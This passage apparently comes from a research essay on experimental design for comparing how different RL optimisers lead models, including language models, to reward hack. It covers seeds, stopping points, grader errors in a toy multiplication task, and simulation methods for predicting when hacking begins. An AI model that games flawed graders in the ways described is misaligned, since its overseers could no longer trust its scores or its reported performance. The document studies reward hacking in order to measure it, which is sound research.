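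Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that 3 to 10 runs per task were typical in the field. They recommend reporting intervals instead of only stating whether a result is statistically significant. A common way to compute these intervals is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed runs with replacement and records how much the estimate varies. Agarwal and colleagues warn that these intervals are too narrow with only three runs.

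Some of their other advice needs changing for a study of exploits. They recommend averaging only the middle half of the scores to reduce the influence of outliers, but this could exclude a rare exploit with an enormous score, like the Q*bert bug. Patterson and colleagues warn against dropping unusual runs. In one of their examples, a standard algorithm failed badly in about 5% of runs, and a sample of ten runs would miss this 60% of the time. An exploit that occurs in 5% of runs would be just as easy to miss.

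They also suggest separate seeds for the agent and the environment, so that two optimisers can face the same starting positions and random disturbances. This removes some of the chance variation between them. The researcher then compares the runs in pairs, and any permutation test should shuffle the labels within each pair. But pairing can't make up for very few runs. As Zhang points out, an exact paired test with five seeds can't give a one-sided p-value below 0.031, even if all five differences have the same sign.

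### When should each optimiser stop?

Two optimisers can be compared after the same number of samples, at the same proxy reward, or at the same distance from the base model, and the choice can change which one looks more prone to reward hacking. Suppose that after 60,000 episodes, policy gradients average 90 points and have found an exploit in 60% of runs, while an evolution strategy averages 70 points and has found one in 10%. Policy gradients look more prone to hacking at equal samples. But if only 5% of their runs used an exploit when they averaged 70 points, the evolution strategy looks more prone at equal reward.

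Matching algorithms by number of samples is usually best for someone choosing one on a fixed budget. It may mislead someone who wants to know which exploits the algorithms eventually reach, because a slow optimiser can look safe when it just hasn't found the exploit yet.

Matching by proxy reward avoids this but creates another problem, because the exploit itself raises the reward. If honest behaviour can't score more than 80 points, every run that reaches 90 must be using an exploit, so comparing the optimisers at 90 points would guarantee that both hack.

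Distance from the base model is hard to measure fairly. In the comparison by Hoy and colleagues, the evolution strategy's parameters drifted 87 times as far as GRPO's in 100 steps. Random drift grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a single step of the evolution strategy would move its parameters almost nine times as far as GRPO's entire run. Matching the two algorithms by parameter distance would therefore mean stopping the evolution strategy before it had learned anything. Comparing the models' output probabilities is better, since it ignores parameter changes that don't affect behaviour.

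Keeping two optimisers close to the same base model can itself make them agree, because both may preserve that model's habits. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) explains that a model that reaches the best trade-off between reward and a KL penalty keeps the base model's ratio between the probabilities of any two answers with equal rewards.

Li and colleagues also found that two learning rates with almost equal proxy reward could support different conclusions about whether training increased hacking. They trained a model with a grader that accepted the same wrong answer to every problem, and measured how much training changed the share of accepted answers that were wrong. At one learning rate, the share rose by 0.03, with a standard error of 0.05, so there was no clear evidence that hacking increased. At the next rate up, it rose by 0.60, and hacking increased in all ten runs.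 Their rule was to choose the smallest of any equally rewarded learning rates, which happened to select the first of these two.

Each optimiser should also get the same number of attempts at finding good settings, because an algorithm that seems to avoid an exploit may just have bad settings. Töpperwien and colleagues tried 64 settings for each of four algorithms on a simulated maze. For one algorithm, 66% of the settings came within a tenth of its best success rate, but for two others only 3% did. If a researcher tried ten random settings for each algorithm, the first would almost certainly get a good one, while each of the other two would have about a 26% chance.

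The researcher should choose the main comparison in advance, save checkpoints throughout training, and report the exploit rate against samples, proxy reward and change in output probabilities. The result can also depend on whether the label describes the final policy or anything the run did during training. Agarwal and colleagues found that reporting an algorithm's best score during training, instead of its final score, could affect a comparison more than the real difference between two algorithms.

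### A crossed design in miniature

Li and colleagues came close to a crossed design, using a task small enough to calculate the probability of every answer. A two-layer network answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems, choosing from 100 possible answers. For each problem, the grader accepted the right answer and one wrong one. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the total number of grader errors fixed.

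One experiment compared a network that used the same parameters for every problem with a policy with separate parameters for each. Each was trained with GRPO and with two simpler policy-gradient setups, using ten seeds per condition. With shared parameters, the more problems accepted the same wrong answer, the more common hacking was at the end of training. This happened under all three methods at every learning rate where training was stable. With separate parameters, the pattern almost disappeared.

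The grader mattered, but the pattern also required shared parameters, which let a reward for the wrong answer on one problem make that answer more likely on others. In a cleaner test, each problem had its own copy of the whole network, and the pattern again almost disappeared. Someone who had seen only the shared network could easily have attributed the pattern to the grader alone, because three training methods agreed.

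With the same network and the higher learning rate, repairing the grader to reject a wrong answer it had accepted on every problem left the model 38 percentage points more accurate than removing the same number of errors scattered across problems. The experiment is a limited test of whether different algorithms converge on the same exploit, because all three methods follow policy gradients and, in the main experiment, each problem offered only one wrong answer to exploit.

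It is hard to change only one thing in an experiment. In one experiment, changing the grader at first also changed the starting model, because the researchers had trained that model on examples of the grader's errors. They then repeated the experiment with a fixed starting model and changed only the grader. Moya and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. GRPO still led to hacking after they fine-tuned their model on a second mixture of examples. But the new mixture changed both how often the model hacked at the start and how it responded to training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either change.

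### A cheaper sequence for large models

The main objection to full crossing is the amount of compute it needs. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, one training run of a 4-billion-parameter language model took about 49 GPU-hours, so 160 runs would take about 7,800. For much larger models, full crossing would be impractical for most researchers.

Some tests need no training. The researcher can sample the base model to see how often it already produces each exploit, and use best-of-n sampling as a second optimiser. Zhang sampled 16 answers per problem before training, and these predicted quite well on which problems wrong programs would later be rewarded (rank correlation 0.80). The researcher can also replay a saved exploit in a changed setup, which takes little compute. If the exploit no longer earns reward there, the researcher may be able to explain why it disappears without training either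 optimiser.

Short cross-starting runs can come next. They need less compute than full runs because each optimiser starts at or near an exploit and doesn't have to discover it.

Small models can then show which components deserve a full test. SimHack, Deng and colleagues' method, uses small runs to predict when hacking will take over in larger ones. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws answers from these probabilities and updates them according to a rule learned from real runs. In simplified form, the rule is:

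Δ′ = (1 + ηA) · Δ + ηb

Δ is how far training has moved each behaviour's log-odds from their starting values, and η is the learning rate. A and b depend on which behaviours appeared in the sample and how well they scored. Training on an answer to one prompt can also change the probabilities of answers to other prompts, so a hack can spread from problem to problem.

Deng and colleagues fitted the rule to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which took about 133 GPU-hours. They then predicted the onset of hacking for eight training recipes with the larger model. Their predictions of the median onset were off by 11% on average, less than half the 24% difference between two groups of five real runs.

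In separate tests, they changed the model size, the order of the prompts, the number of answers per prompt and the learning rate one at a time. The method usually predicted the direction of the effect, for example that hacking would start earlier with more answers per prompt. These tests are a partial model for the experiment described here, because they used only GRPO and put all hacks into one category. The method allows more categories, so a researcher could track each exploit separately and fit one rule for each optimiser. To find interactions between components, the researcher would also have to change more than one at once.

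The full-scale experiment can then focus on the component still in doubt after the earlier tests. For a language model, this might be the base model. Two optimisers, two base models and twelve seeds make 48 runs, or about 2,350 GPU-hours at the rate above, which is 30% of the full design. The researcher should fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks convincing makes false positives more likely.

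This sequence can miss interactions among components that the researcher never changes together at full scale. Small models can also mislead, because larger networks sometimes find exploits that smaller ones don't, as Pan and colleagues saw in the traffic simulation. To check for this, the researcher can run the large model a few times with each optimiser early on. If the large model doesn't find the same exploits as the small one, the small-model results are a poor guide to which components to test.
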